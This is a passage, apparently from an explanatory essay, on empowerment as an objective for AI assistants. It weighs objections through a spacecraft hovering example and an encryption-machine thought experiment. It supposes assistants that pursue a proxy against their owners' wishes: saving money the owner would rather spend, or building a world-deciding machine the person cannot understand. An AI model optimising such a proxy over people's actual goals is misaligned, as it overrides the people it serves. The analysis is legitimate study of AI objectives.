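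Supporters reply that the horizon in this game was too short. If hovering used up fuel and the pilot had a life to lead after landing, a longer horizon would favour landing. This is plausible for the spacecraft, but it doesn't settle how far ahead an assistant should look, since one with a very long horizon may save money that its owner would rather spend. Some supporters therefore suggest using a model of people's actual values for the near future and empowerment for the distant future. But differences between people's goals matter in the distant future too, because two societies with equally abundant resources could use them for very different purposes.

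Another objection is that a person can influence the future without controlling it. Suppose an AI system gives someone a machine that encrypts everything they type and uses the result to decide the fate of the world. Each message would lead to a different future, so the person's objective empowerment would be enormous. But if they could not break the code, they would have no idea which message led to which future, and their subjective empowerment would be close to zero. An assistant that maximised objective empowerment might have a reason to build this machine, while one that maximised subjective empowerment would at least have to give the person the encryption key.
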